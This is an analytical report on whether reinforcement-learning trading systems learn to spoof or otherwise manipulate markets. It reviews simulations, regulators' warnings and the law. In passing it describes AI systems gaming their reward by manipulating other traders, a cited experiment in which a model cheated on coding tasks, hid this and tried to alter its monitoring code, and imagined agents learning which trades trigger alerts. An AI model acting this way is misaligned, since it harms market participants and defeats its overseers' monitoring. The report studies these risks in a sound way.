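Byrd judged whether the agent was spoofing by using a neural network that scores a sequence of orders from 0 to 1. The agent averaged 0.755 across all bid sizes. A program he had written to spoof scored 0.842, and an honest program scored 0.000. The agent also had rare but catastrophic losses, which he suspects occurred when somebody filled its false bids.

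With bids of 1,500 shares, the ten book-reading traders together lost about $5 million a day. The agent received $121,000 of this, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book. These totals come from multiplying the average for each type of trader by the number of traders of that type. Any real firm losing money at this rate would change its strategy or stop trading, but the simulated traders carried on, which made spoofing much easier to learn.

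Byrd rewarded the agent only for profit and did nothing during training to push it towards spoofing, so the agent discovered the sequence itself. But before training the agent, he had written a spoofing program that used the same six actions and checked that it made money in the same market, so he already knew that profitable spoofing was possible there. The action that replaces an old bid also corresponds to a step in that program, which moved its false bids to keep them close to the market.

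The restricted version provides the clearest evidence for the argument. It traded in the same market for the same reward but could not place passive bids or cancel orders, and it earned $405 without manipulation. This result fits the premise about placing and cancelling orders and supports the claim that firms can prevent learned spoofing by limiting the action set.

### Steering the agent away from spoofing

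A firm may not want to give up so much flexibility. Byrd's alternative kept all six actions and penalised sequences that look like spoofing. He needed a recogniser for this, because no one has a definition of spoofing precise enough to program directly.

To train the recogniser, he coded a spoofer by hand and ran it in the simulated market in many configurations. He recorded every order and cancellation by every trader and cut the records into sequences of 20 messages. He labelled a sequence "spoofing" if it came from the spoofer in its manipulative mode. This produced about 2.6 million examples, 3.2% of them spoofing.

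The final network used only whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On sequences outside its training data, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

Identifying the spoofer was probably easier in the simulation than it would be on a real exchange. Its pattern of placing and cancelling orders was almost enough by itself to identify it, so probably no other program in the simulation behaved much like it. On a real exchange, market makers also place and cancel orders on both sides all day.

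Byrd used the recogniser's score Θ in two ways. In reward shaping, a profit *r* counts only as

*r* × (1 − Θ),

so a $100 profit after a sequence with a score of 0.9 would be worth $10 to the learner. In action reranking, the system adds each possible next action to its recent history, scores the result, and becomes less likely to choose actions with a high score.

| Agent | Mean daily profit | Mean recogniser score |
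|---|---|---|
| Honest program | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner without guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learner with reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Learner with action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 |

Guidance thus reduced the agent's profit by about two-thirds. The $61,764 figure matches the run with bids of 2,500 shares, one of the least profitable. The guided agents made over 80% less than the best run, which used bids of 1,500 shares, but they avoided the catastrophic losses.

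The guided agents still earned about 40 times as much as the honest program, and the book-reading traders still lost around $85,000 each per day, compared with $1,654 when the honest program was trading. Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof. But they may have spoofed occasionally while keeping a low average score, or the penalty for spoofing may have led them to a related way of exploiting the same traders that the recogniser had never seen. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only what the recogniser detects.

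### When a market maker does best by spoofing

Cartea and colleagues looked for general conditions under which a market maker's best strategy includes spoofing, whereas a simulation shows what one learner did in one market. Under those conditions, any algorithm that finds the best strategy would learn to spoof, whatever its internal design.

Their market maker acts at fixed intervals. At each step it knows whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy, and how many units of the stock it holds. It can post a small or a large limit order at the best price on either side, buy or sell one unit immediately, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders expire before the next step, so the algorithm never decides to cancel anything. The reward at each step is

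*Y* − *αq*²,

where *Y* is the change in wealth, *q* is the number of units held after the step (negative if the market maker has sold more than it owns) and *α* measures its aversion to holding inventory. Holding two units costs 4*α* per step and holding three costs 9*α*. The algorithm maximises the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less.

Cartea and colleagues define spoofing in this model as a large order on one side followed, at the next step, by an order on the other side. It pays because the state of the book affects how likely an order is to trade. They estimated these chances from the Nasdaq data. For Cisco shares over one second they were:

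| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order at the best ask | 0.93% | 1.51% | 3.84% |
| Buy order at the best bid | 4.00% | 1.54% | 1.09% |

Suppose the algorithm holds two units of Cisco while the book is sell-heavy. A sell order has a 0.93% chance of trading in the next second. If the algorithm posts a large bid instead, the book in the model becomes buy-heavy at the next step, and a sell order's chance rises to 3.84%. But somebody may fill the bid first, leaving the algorithm with three units.

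A small bid would carry the same risk as the large one, because the model assumes that at most one unit of a large order can trade. The two bids also have the same immediate expected reward and differ only in their effect on the book. When the algorithm chooses the large bid, the only benefit is therefore misleading other traders, even though the reward function has no term for them.

The main theorem requires three things of a market:

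- Sell orders trade most easily in a buy-heavy book and least easily in a sell-heavy one, and buy orders the reverse.
- In a buy-heavy book, a sell order is more likely to trade than a buy order.
- In a sell-heavy book, a buy order is more likely to trade than a sell order.

If these conditions hold and large orders can tilt the order book, the best strategy includes spoofing for some range of *α*. All six stocks met the conditions at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. This is to be expected, since the conditions mostly describe how order books normally behave, and it means that opportunities to spoof are not unusual. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so spoofing may still be optimal in a market that fails them.

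Whether the algorithm uses the opportunity depends on *α*. For a market maker that is very averse to inventory, the risk of having a large order filled is too great, and above a certain value of *α* the best strategy never spoofs while it holds inventory. As tolerance for inventory rises, spoofing becomes optimal in more situations. It becomes optimal in fewer situations as the gap between the best bid and ask narrows, because there is less to earn from trading with limit orders, and it disappears in the limit of a zero gap.

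This is probably the most worrying result for a firm that means well. A risk manager might lower *α* just to let the system hold larger positions. The best strategy could then change from honest market making to spoofing, even though the action set and the trading logic stayed the same.

The theorem assumes that a large order always tilts the book. Cartea and colleagues then relaxed this assumption by letting some large orders fail to tilt it. For most of the stocks, the result held up to a maximum failure rate of between 20% and 50%. For Cisco and Intel the maximum was between 4% and 20%, so a false order in those stocks would have to work at least 80% to 96% of the time.

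Some of the orders classed as spoofing in the model don't fit the usual definition. With Amazon data at five-second intervals, in the one situation the paper plots, spoofing was optimal only when the market maker was better off if its large order traded. It would then own an extra unit and have a good chance of selling it quickly at a profit. With Cisco data, spoofing was optimal in a similar range of *α*, but also in a range where the market maker was better off if the order did not trade. A law that defines spoofing by an intent to cancel would seem to cover only the spoofing in that second range.

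García Arenas's doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (2025), contains a newer version of the model and uses different terms. García Arenas calls all the sequences "quote-based manipulation" and reserves "spoofing" for the special case in which the market maker prefers that nobody fills the large order. By that definition, the Amazon example would no longer be spoofing. García Arenas also finds that manipulation can still arise when the stock's value has a trend, when several units of the large order can trade, and when orders can stand at several prices.

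The designers didn't ask for manipulation or offer it as a single action, so in that sense it was undirected. But they did build in the market's response. The model represents the other traders as a table of probabilities, and one of its rules makes a large order change the book. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the best strategy. For their single market maker, Cartea and colleagues calculated that strategy from the known probabilities, which is much easier than finding it by trial and error in a noisy market. In the simulations with Amazon's five-second figures, the resulting strategies averaged between 20 and 27 spoofs in 50 steps, so often that a surveillance team would almost certainly notice.

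They did use trial-and-error learning when they added a second market maker. Both algorithms began with the calculated strategy and adjusted it by Q-learning until neither's strategy had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. When both started without inventory, they took advantage of each other's false orders. With Cisco data at one-second intervals and four units of inventory each at the start, the more risk-averse algorithm stopped spoofing completely, while the other spoofed about 13 times in 50 steps. The first could benefit from the second's false orders without posting opposing ones that would cancel them out. This shows that learning can combine spoofing with something close to tacit collusion, but not that the algorithms would have discovered spoofing, since both already spoofed when the learning began.

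### Manipulation without false orders

A profit-seeking learner could also manipulate a market using only orders it is willing to have filled. One target is a financial benchmark, a published price used to determine what the parties to other contracts owe each other. If the benchmark is based on trades, someone who holds such a contract can gain by trading at bad prices to move the benchmark. In a hypothetical example, a trader loses $200 by overpaying for shares, which raises the benchmark by one cent. The trader also holds a contract that pays $1,000 for each cent the benchmark rises, so the trader ends up $800 ahead.

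Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, tested this view in a simulated market where the manipulator learned some of its strategies through deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse on its market trades but gained significantly more from the benchmark. Other traders, and anyone with a contract on the opposite side of the benchmark, were likely to lose.

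The background traders were "zero-intelligence" traders, which don't try to learn from the order book, so spoofing would have been useless against them. Manipulating the benchmark still worked because it requires trades at the right prices and doesn't depend on misleading anyone. Allowing an execution algorithm to send orders on only one side would therefore not be enough of a safeguard here, since a system that can only buy may still be able to push a benchmark up.

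The researchers set the agent up as a manipulator and gave it a payoff that depended on the benchmark, so it only had to find the tactics. A real firm might create the same incentive by accident. Firms hold contracts tied to benchmarks for ordinary reasons, such as to protect against price changes. If a firm rewarded a trading system for the value of its whole portfolio, including those contracts, the system could increase its reward by moving the benchmark in the firm's favor.

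Of the experiments, Mizuta's *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) gave its learner the actions least suggestive of manipulation. The learner was a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate strategies, keeps the more profitable ones, and produces new candidates by mixing and randomly altering them. The strategies could only buy, sell or do nothing, so spoofing, which requires cancelling orders, was impossible. Mizuta did not intend to build a manipulator.

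The algorithm nevertheless arrived at manipulation as its best investment strategy. Its trades started a price movement, trend-following traders prolonged it, and the algorithm profited from it. The 2026 Wharton research on AI speculators is about a similar weakness.

Mizuta built in that weakness by including trend-followers in the simulated market, and he reported only one run, so we can't tell how often the algorithm would reach the same strategy. The result is also harder to call manipulation, because every order was genuine and from the outside the trades might look like those of someone who correctly predicted a trend. But the algorithm caused the trend it profited from. It could not have learned to do this on replayed historical data, because its trades would not have moved the recorded prices.

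## The view that it is a risk to watch, with no recorded case

Financial regulators broadly accept that a profit-seeking system that learns from experience could discover how to manipulate a market. They have not reported that one did so on a real exchange, and they treat the possibility as something to monitor. They base some of their statements on what they or firms have observed, some on dangers inferred from experiments, and some on a future they have imagined. The verb usually indicates which ("might learn", "may discover"), but people can easily drop the "might" or "may" when they repeat the statement.

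### Hall's imaginary traders

The most detailed warning came from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) asked whether neural networks could one day choose and carry out trading strategies themselves, and how that would affect markets. He called it an "extended thought experiment" and named two imaginary systems.

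Val estimates what an asset is worth and buys it when it is cheap. Hall feared that many firms would end up with similar systems that would react to a crisis in the same way. Flo, the system relevant to manipulation, tries to predict what other traders will do. It trains by reinforcement learning in a market full of other learning agents, and it can profit from the sudden shifts in supply and demand that would cause Val losses. At the extreme, Hall said, "Flo might learn" that an unstable market offers the largest profits. It would then have an incentive to make any shock worse, and this might not be apparent until a shock occurred.

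Flo could do this without placing false orders. If prices were already falling, it could sell, push them down further and buy back more cheaply. An observer might mistake this for a correct forecast, as with the learner in Mizuta's simulation, which profited from a trend it had started.

Flo's lesson would also be harder to learn than spoofing, because crises are rare. Suppose that 1% of trading days are normally stressed and that aggressive selling by Flo would raise this to 1.5%. For the difference to stand out from chance by two standard errors, Flo would need *n* days of each way of trading, where

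2 × √((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / *n*) = 0.005.

This makes *n* nearly 4,000 days, or about 16 years of live trading with each method, whereas a spoofer can repeat its tactic many times a day. Flo could train in a simulator instead, but then its designers would have decided how crises start and whether one trader can make them worse. Flo might also learn from the frequent small bursts of volatility in markets, and then apply what it learned to a large one.

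Hall presented Flo as a hypothetical system. He said that the risks came from possible future systems "rather than anything I am seeing in the market today", and that the views were his own. He also expected trading firms to be cautious because an unpredictable system can lose them money.

In April 2025 the whole committee took up one member's thought experiment and published it as a concern. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) considers what could happen if firms give advanced trading models more autonomy. The FPC wrote that such models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make those events more likely. It added no evidence for this particular step.

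### Conclusions drawn from experiments

Other warnings have more evidence behind them. Hall's concern about collusion came partly from the Wharton research on simulated traders, and he described two ways they reached high profits. When prices contained little noise, the traders learned price-trigger strategies, in which each trader holds back as long as the price suggests that the others are doing the same, and trades aggressively if it suggests that someone has stopped. When there was too much noise for this to work, they learned to trade too cautiously, which had a similar effect. In some settings their profits came close to those of a full cartel, while prices carried less information and the market became less liquid.

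This is evidence that learners can arrive at harmful behaviour without instructions, at least in a simulation, but the behaviour was tacit collusion, not spoofing. The FPC grouped the two, naming collusion "or other forms of market manipulation" as a danger and writing that such behaviour "might emerge without the human manager's intention or awareness". Its reasons were that some models can learn while interacting with other agents and that people have trouble explaining their outputs. Both reasons support the claim that such behaviour could emerge. For spoofing, the simulations by Byrd and by Cartea and colleagues are stronger support than the collusion research.

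The AFM is more specific about spoofing. It wrote in its April 2026 study that a self-learning algorithm "may discover" the tactic, and in the next sentence that such a model "merely learns that it works". The second phrase still describes a hypothetical algorithm, but it would read as a finding if quoted alone.

The AFM's general argument is about specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The regulator illustrates many of its other risks with events or products from finance, but its box on learned manipulation uses a computer game, in which an agent that was supposed to win a boat race drove in circles collecting bonus points. The example illustrates the mechanism well but gives no evidence of how often trading systems behave like this.

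The study also cites research showing that training a language model on one narrow task can cause it to misbehave in unrelated ones. The AFM notes that this effect, known as emergent misalignment, seems stronger in more capable models. The study also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, then began to hide what it was doing and tried to alter the code that monitored it. The AFM applies the first finding to trading only if generative AI is part of the process. The boat race is a closer comparison for a conventional market-making system trained by reinforcement learning.

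The AFM's overview of risks lists learned manipulation under harmful outcomes from self-learning algorithms. The AFM defines a risk as developments, conditions and behaviours that "can lead to undesirable outcomes in the markets", so the overview can rate a risk's likelihood and potential impact even if it has never happened. The regulator calls the study exploratory and says it is neither exhaustive nor definitive.

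The same study also describes a "dystopian scenario" set ten years in the future. In it, agents "simply learn" which sequences of actions move prices profitably. They also learn which of their trades set off alerts and which are easiest to justify. Market abuse arises from the combined behaviour of millions of algorithms. The AFM pairs this with a utopian scenario, in which trading agents refuse to carry out manipulative orders, and writes that neither is a realistic endpoint.

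### What regulators have observed

There is much less direct information about what trading firms do. The AFM's 2022 investigation examined firms' algorithms in the most detail, and it found no reinforcement learning at four proprietary traders. The Bank of England has spoken to market contacts about high-frequency traders and hedge funds that use systematic strategies. Its Financial Policy Committee learned from these conversations that firms used neural networks largely within rule-based systems and with a person involved, but were also experimenting with networks that could trade with minimal human involvement.

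That second observation shows that some firms want the kind of system that could learn to manipulate. The FPC said a shortage of data was one obstacle. A model has to learn when to buy and sell, how much to trade, how other participants react and how much risk the firm will accept. This takes far more good data than forecasting a price, and in many markets the data do not exist. Another obstacle is that a network may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those it trained on, and expose the firm to large losses. The committee added, again as a possibility, that a sufficiently autonomous model could ignore the rules on market abuse.

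Surveys cover more firms, but their questions are about AI in general. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the October 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA found that 80% of those who answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. About 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% with broad autonomy.

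The 2% figure that people usually quote is probably the wrong one for this question. A market-making system that can post and cancel bids and asks within a position limit is acting within defined restrictions, but it could still spoof. The 46% includes any such systems, along with agents that only sort documents. ESMA's survey of European firms has the same limitation, since it counts AI uses without showing which orders each system can send.

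Officials' reassurances can also be narrower than they sound. In October 2025 Hall gave evidence to the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises British financial policy. Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Gerace (2025) reported in *AI in finance not a systemic risk yet but needs monitoring* that Hall also called for constant vigilance. A systemic risk threatens the financial system as a whole. An algorithm that had learned to spoof in one thinly traded share would break the market's rules without posing that threat, so the Bank's assessment could be correct even if such an algorithm existed.

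In November 2026, the FPC wrote in the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents "have further illustrated" how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. These incidents make the general worry about agents more credible, but the committee cited them to explain why cyber and operational risks had grown, not as evidence of market manipulation. That same month, according to Jakubowski, Hall's warning about trading agents was still that they "could engage in collusive behaviour".

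American regulators have mostly been working out how existing rules apply to AI. In December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding firms of their obligations when they use AI, and the agency's panel of 28 October 2026 considered the same question for autonomous trading agents. Regulators can ask these questions before anything has gone wrong, so their asking is not evidence of a hidden case. In his speech, Hall cited a 2020 staff report from the SEC, which regulates American securities markets, among other work, when he described how high-frequency algorithms predict other traders' orders. Some submit small orders and watch the response. Hall noted that such algorithms had not historically relied on deep learning, so the report supports the claim that probing other traders is profitable but leaves open whether a machine would start doing it by itself.

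The main statements from the Bank and the AFM rest on the following:

| Statement | Operative words | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, May 2024: a system profits from instability | "might learn" | Imagined |
| Bank of England, April 2025: models make stress more likely | "might learn" | Imagined |
| Bank of England, April 2025: manipulation without intent | "might emerge" | Inferred from how models learn among other agents |
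| Bank of England, April 2025: firms try out autonomous strategies | "are experimenting" | Observed, through market contacts |
| AFM, April 2026: an algorithm spoofs | "may discover" | Inferred from research on specification gaming |
| AFM, April 2026: agents manipulate markets in ten years' time | "simply learn" | Imagined |
| AFM, April 2026: fully autonomous trading by AI agents | "is not widespread" | Stated as an observation |
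| Bank of England, November 2026: agents are hard to control | "have further illustrated" | Observed, and cited for cyber and operational risk |

### What the monitoring would catch

Watching for manipulation works only if the watchers can detect it. In 2025 the Bank of England listed the sources it used to follow AI in financial markets: survey answers about the use of AI in important trading decisions, conversations with firms and their supervisors, data on volatility and positions, and outside research. These sources could show that learning systems were becoming common, but would be unlikely to reveal that one of them was spoofing, because the evidence for that is in the sequence of individual orders and cancellations. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee named reports of AI-related incidents as a possible future source and wrote that it would be important to know about "near misses".

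This gap is reasonable, because the FPC's job is to protect the stability of the system, while the FCA enforces the rules against market abuse. But it makes a committee member's statement that nothing has turned up weak evidence about spoofing. None of the regulators' studies and surveys, as they describe them, involved searching a firm's order records for learned manipulation.

Most of the Bank's recent work is about herding, in which many traders make the same trades at the same time. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's tests of AI agents would focus on herding. In June Breeden spoke of a possible "market meltdown". She was worried that agents might all respond in the same way to the same signal, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*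 (2026). Such a meltdown would not require manipulation, and every system involved could be following its instructions.

The Bank is studying this in a joint project with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The central banks plan to compare these agents with ones that follow simple rules, find out what makes the language-model agents' behaviour correlated, see how they amplify stress and test ways of influencing them. The BIS does not list manipulation among these aims.

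Project Logos could still produce a surprising result relevant to this question if its agents trade through an order book and can cancel their orders. If each agent only chooses how much of every asset to hold, spoofing is impossible by design, and a finding that no agent spoofed would be uninformative. Either way, its agents are language models, whereas the learners in the spoofing experiments learned their strategies from the profits of repeated trading, so the two kinds of system might fail in different ways.

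Hall seemed aware that the Bank could be watching for the wrong thing. He told the MPs that part of the job was to ask "are we wrong?" and whether there was a new risk that nobody had thought of. Regulators have already thought of learned manipulation, but the Bank's monitoring is mainly set up to find a different risk.

### The case for warning early

Regulators who wait for a confirmed case may find that learning systems have already replaced some human traders. Hall explained that money moves to the traders who perform best, so if a system outperforms people in some area, the people lose their funding and leave. He had seen this happen. Early in his career, he would prepare several possible trades before the release of American employment figures, then rush to carry out the one that fitted the news. He said no sensible person now expects to make money consistently this way. If learning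 systems took over other kinds of trading, a regulator that discovered a problem with them could not simply ask firms to go back to human traders.

Some safeguards are also easier to build before a system goes live. Hall suggested adapting a method Anthropic published in 2022, which trains a neural network to follow a written "constitution". A trading firm could include the rules against market abuse in its constitution. He was cautiously optimistic, but wanted firms to test whether a system had learned to value compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught". He also wanted them to keep reinforcing the rules, because new training can erase what a network learned earlier.

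The AFM is less hopeful. It warns that harmful behaviour may survive even when the objective includes constraints, and that later training can weaken them. Byrd's results are consistent with this: his penalty greatly reduced behaviour that looked like spoofing but did not bring the average score to zero. If the AFM is right, a firm cannot check its system just once before leaving it to retrain. Regulators would have to monitor the system's live trading, and they need time to set that up. The AFM also wants clear standards of accountability before firms deploy trading agents at scale.

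Hall's Flo scenario gives another reason for not waiting: the harmful behaviour stays hidden on ordinary days, so the first recorded case might also be a crisis. Besides the usual tests of whether a firm would survive a shock, he proposed stress tests that look for hidden incentives to amplify one. This argument is weaker for spoofing, because a system that had learned to spoof would probably do it often, leaving a trail of orders that somebody could find before much harm was done.

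In 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal reported that the Bank disagreed and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to tell whether systemic risks are developing and to choose measures that support responsible adoption.

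An early warning does little harm if it leads only to testing and better records. It would do more harm if it discouraged useful systems. The FPC thinks that AI could make markets more efficient and might make forced sales in a crisis less likely by improving how firms manage risk. Hall also wanted to allow the "positive possibilities". Neither proposed a ban, and simulations seem to be enough to justify the measures they did propose.

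### How a hypothetical comes to look like evidence

The objection to all this is that a possibility starts to sound like a fact when enough respected institutions repeat it. The FMSB comes close to saying this when it asks for a debate less influenced by theory. Its members have an obvious interest in making that argument, but some examples support it.

The headline of Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* described Hall's 2024 speech as a Bank of England warning "against AI trading strategies", though the article said that the views were personal. The headline also left out that Hall had discussed imaginary future systems and had ended by hoping that markets could benefit safely from the technology.

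The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has an entry on Breeden's warning in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The entry, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), has a summary written by AI. The reason given for including it is that trading agents "could plausibly lead to significant harm". That may qualify the speech as a hazard under the monitor's rules, but someone who counted the entries on AI trading without opening them would be including a central banker's warning about something that had not happened.

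The AFM attributes the boat-racing experiment to Google DeepMind, although OpenAI carried it out and published it in 2016. The mistake doesn't affect the AFM's argument, but it suggests that the example had been retold several times before it appeared in a report on capital markets.

Citations between regulators have a larger effect, because they can make it look as if several authorities independently found the same problem. The AFM published its 2022 investigation of Dutch trading firms in 2023. Hall cited it in a 2024 speech, the FPC cited Hall in a 2025 report, and the AFM's 2026 study lists all three among its sources, along with ESMA's survey and a March 2025 consultation report by IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. In the chain from the AFM through Hall to the FPC, the direct information about trading firms comes from the AFM's investigation and the FPC's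 talks with market contacts, and neither produced an example of learned manipulation.

The warnings may still be right. Regulators mostly said only that algorithms "might" or "may" manipulate markets, and learning algorithms did find manipulative strategies in simulations. But ten reports that an algorithm "may discover" spoofing, all relying on the same experiments, give us no more reason than one report does to think that one has done so in a live market.

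Reassuring statements also pass from one source to another. Breeden relied on the FMSB's review, and the AFM lists the same review among the sources for the study in which it calls fully autonomous trading "not widespread". If the practitioners who contributed to the review were mistaken or discreet about what their firms were running, two public authorities could now be repeating the error.

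## The view that it makes no difference whether the strategy was learned

The views so far all treat the origin of a trading strategy as important, but it may not matter to someone who mainly wants to know who should answer for the harm. On this view, a firm that profits from false orders is responsible for them whether a programmer wrote the strategy or training produced it. The principle is persuasive. It mostly matches the law in Europe and Britain, but only partly in the United States, where the ban on spoofing depends on intent.

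### Why the firm should answer for it

Before a learning system can trade in a market, a firm has to pick its reward function and action set, decide that it is ready and connect it to an exchange. The firm also keeps the profits. In the earlier example of a system selling 1,000 shares, the system could learn to post the false bid only because somebody had let it post bids while selling. It kept posting them because its reward included the extra money but no penalty for deception. Although nobody chose spoofing, people at the firm set up conditions in which it would be profitable, and they had warning from published experiments that a learner might find it.

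There is also an argument from incentives. Suppose a control that costs $200,000 a year would cut the chance of learned spoofing in that year from 10% to 1%. If regulators catch half of all cases and the fine is $5 million, the control saves the firm an average of

0.09 × 0.5 × $5,000,000 = $225,000,

so it is worth buying. If "the system learned it by itself" were a valid excuse, the control would save nothing, and a firm would do best to train its systems on profit and never look closely at their orders.

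The AFM takes this view, writing in April 2026 that using self-learning models "does not dilute this responsibility". It also proposes that every agent able to submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a legally accountable person or company. If an agent creates another agent, the new one would inherit its parent's regulatory status. A firm then couldn't disown a spoofing program by saying that another of its programs had created it.

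The proposal is for a future in which agents trade with each other. The AFM would hold responsible those who "design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit from" an agent, who could be a software supplier, a bank and an asset manager. A named sponsor gives the regulator someone to pursue, but does not settle how the three should share the blame.

### Four kinds of human involvement

Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, a law dissertation at the University of Hamburg, distinguishes four scenarios by how far people are involved in the manipulation. The names below are Azzutti's, but the examples are not:

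| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| AI as a victim | A spoofer's false bid misleads a firm's price predictor |
| Traditional unintended consequences | A faulty program reacts to its own orders and floods the book |
| Conscious misuse by humans | A trader has a program written to spoof |
| Autonomous misconduct by AI | A market-making system discovers spoofing in training |

Someone who thinks a strategy's origin is irrelevant would treat the last two scenarios alike. This is harder under the law, because many legal rules assume the third scenario and depend on finding a person who planned the manipulation. Azzutti finds significant gaps even in the EU's rules and recommends a clearer, "harm-centric" definition of manipulation and stronger liability for those behind a system. These recommendations support the principle that firms should answer for what their systems learn, but the gaps suggest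 that the law does not yet fully apply it.

### American law

In American futures markets, the Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or ...". It also bans trading that "is of the character of" spoofing. This wording does not extend the ban to a machine's version of spoofing, because the CFTC's guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), requires intent "beyond recklessness". Reckless, negligent or accidental trading is therefore not spoofing.

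The guidance is otherwise fairly strict. Trading firms asked the CFTC to require proof that a trader wanted to manipulate the market, but it refused, saying that an intent to cancel is enough. A single order can break the law, even if it is partly filled. The CFTC infers intent from the circumstances, including the trader's pattern of orders and fills.

The law applies to persons, and a trained model is not one, even if its policy makes it almost certain from the start that it will cancel a bid. Saying that the model "intends" to cancel may still be a useful way to predict its behaviour. A regulator can usually attribute an employee's intent to the employer, but if no employee intended to cancel the bids, there is no intent to attribute.

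The broader provisions require less proof. Rule 180.1, as reproduced on FindLaw, makes it unlawful to "intentionally or recklessly" use a manipulative device in connection with futures, swaps or commodities. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), which introduced the rule, treats conduct as reckless if it falls so far below ordinary care that the person could hardly have been unaware of what they were doing. Negligence and honest mistakes don't qualify. The CFTC doesn't need to show that the price became artificial. It can also use this rule together with the spoofing ban, as it did in a case whose ruling appears on Justia.

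Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to establish manipulation under Rule 180.1. The law firm Clifford Chance notes that an older manipulation offence required specific intent to manipulate. Congress borrowed the wording behind the rule from Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, and the firm argues that Congress showed no wish to depart from that section's mental-state requirement. The Supreme Court has said that "manipulative" in Section 10(b) implies intentional or wilful conduct. The CFTC, however, cites an appeal court that found it sufficient under Section 10(b) to allege reckless participation in a manipulation.

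Shares raise similar problems. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray say that proving intent is a key difficulty under both Section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself. The SEC has an easier option in part of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which requires it to prove only negligence and covers practices that operate as a fraud on buyers. This could fit a system that uses false bids to sell shares at a higher price. It fits less well if the system uses false asks to buy shares at a lower price, because the victims are then sellers.

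### European and British law

The Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) is the EU's law on manipulation and insider dealing, and Britain has kept its own version. *Article 12 Market manipulation* defines manipulation to include placing an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. This part of the definition doesn't mention intent. The drafters made spreading false information manipulation only if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false, but they set no such requirement for orders.

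A trader has a defence if they can establish that they had legitimate reasons for the orders and that the orders conformed with a market practice the regulator accepts. Senator Carl Levin asked the CFTC to put a similar burden on American traders when it was writing Rule 180.1, but the agency left the burden of proof with the party bringing the case.

Article 12 also covers "any other behaviour" that gives a false signal, so a learned tactic doesn't have to resemble one that regulators already know. Regulators wouldn't need this catch-all for a spoofing system, because it places orders, and the article expressly includes orders sent or cancelled by algorithms. The AFM thinks the phrase may need a new interpretation to cover people who poison the data that trading models use.

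The test is hard to apply even if it leaves out intent. A large bid is a real offer that anyone can fill, and honest market makers also cancel bids moments after placing them without anyone calling those bids false. If the trader's purpose doesn't matter, a regulator has to find the falsehood in how the system behaves, for example in large bids that it cancels whenever its own small asks have traded. The Amazon example from Cartea and colleagues would be a hard case under MAR, because the market maker there was better off if somebody filled its large order.

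Intent still matters in British enforcement too. Pegden (2024) writes in *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* that the FCA may infer manipulative intent from order and trading data when it has no other evidence of it. The FCA could draw the same inference from a pattern that a system learned, even if nobody intended to manipulate the market. Criminal liability is harder to establish. EU law requires member states to make serious manipulation a crime only when it is intentional, so a firm that did not expect its system to manipulate the market would be more likely to face a fine.

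### One case under each set of rules

Suppose a firm runs a market-making system trained by reinforcement learning. For three months, it posts large bids, sells at the higher price they produce, and then cancels them. Its developers check its profits and positions every day but never look at the sequence of its orders, so they don't know it is doing this. According to the logs, it cancels 98% of its orders.

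The cancellation rate alone proves little. An honest market maker that replaces 49 quotes for every one that trades also cancels 98% of its orders. The first annex to *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (MAR, 2014) lists warning signs for regulators to consider, including how far orders change the visible book before the trader withdraws them. Under the annex, these signs do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves.

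In an American futures market, the spoofing charge should fail if the firm can prove its account. The firm would need that proof because the CFTC would begin with an order record that looks deliberate. Starkweather and Nelken (2019) point out in *Artificial Intent* that prosecutors of Michael Coscia could use testimony from his programmer and the design of his software. The same kind of evidence would help the firm here if its design documents describe ordinary market making and its developers testify that they never asked for false orders.

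A charge under Rule 180.1 depends on how careless the firm was. Failing to study the order sequences is probably negligence. The firm's conduct would look more like recklessness if its developers had seen the system spoof in a simulator and put it into a live market anyway, or had switched off a check because it reduced profits.

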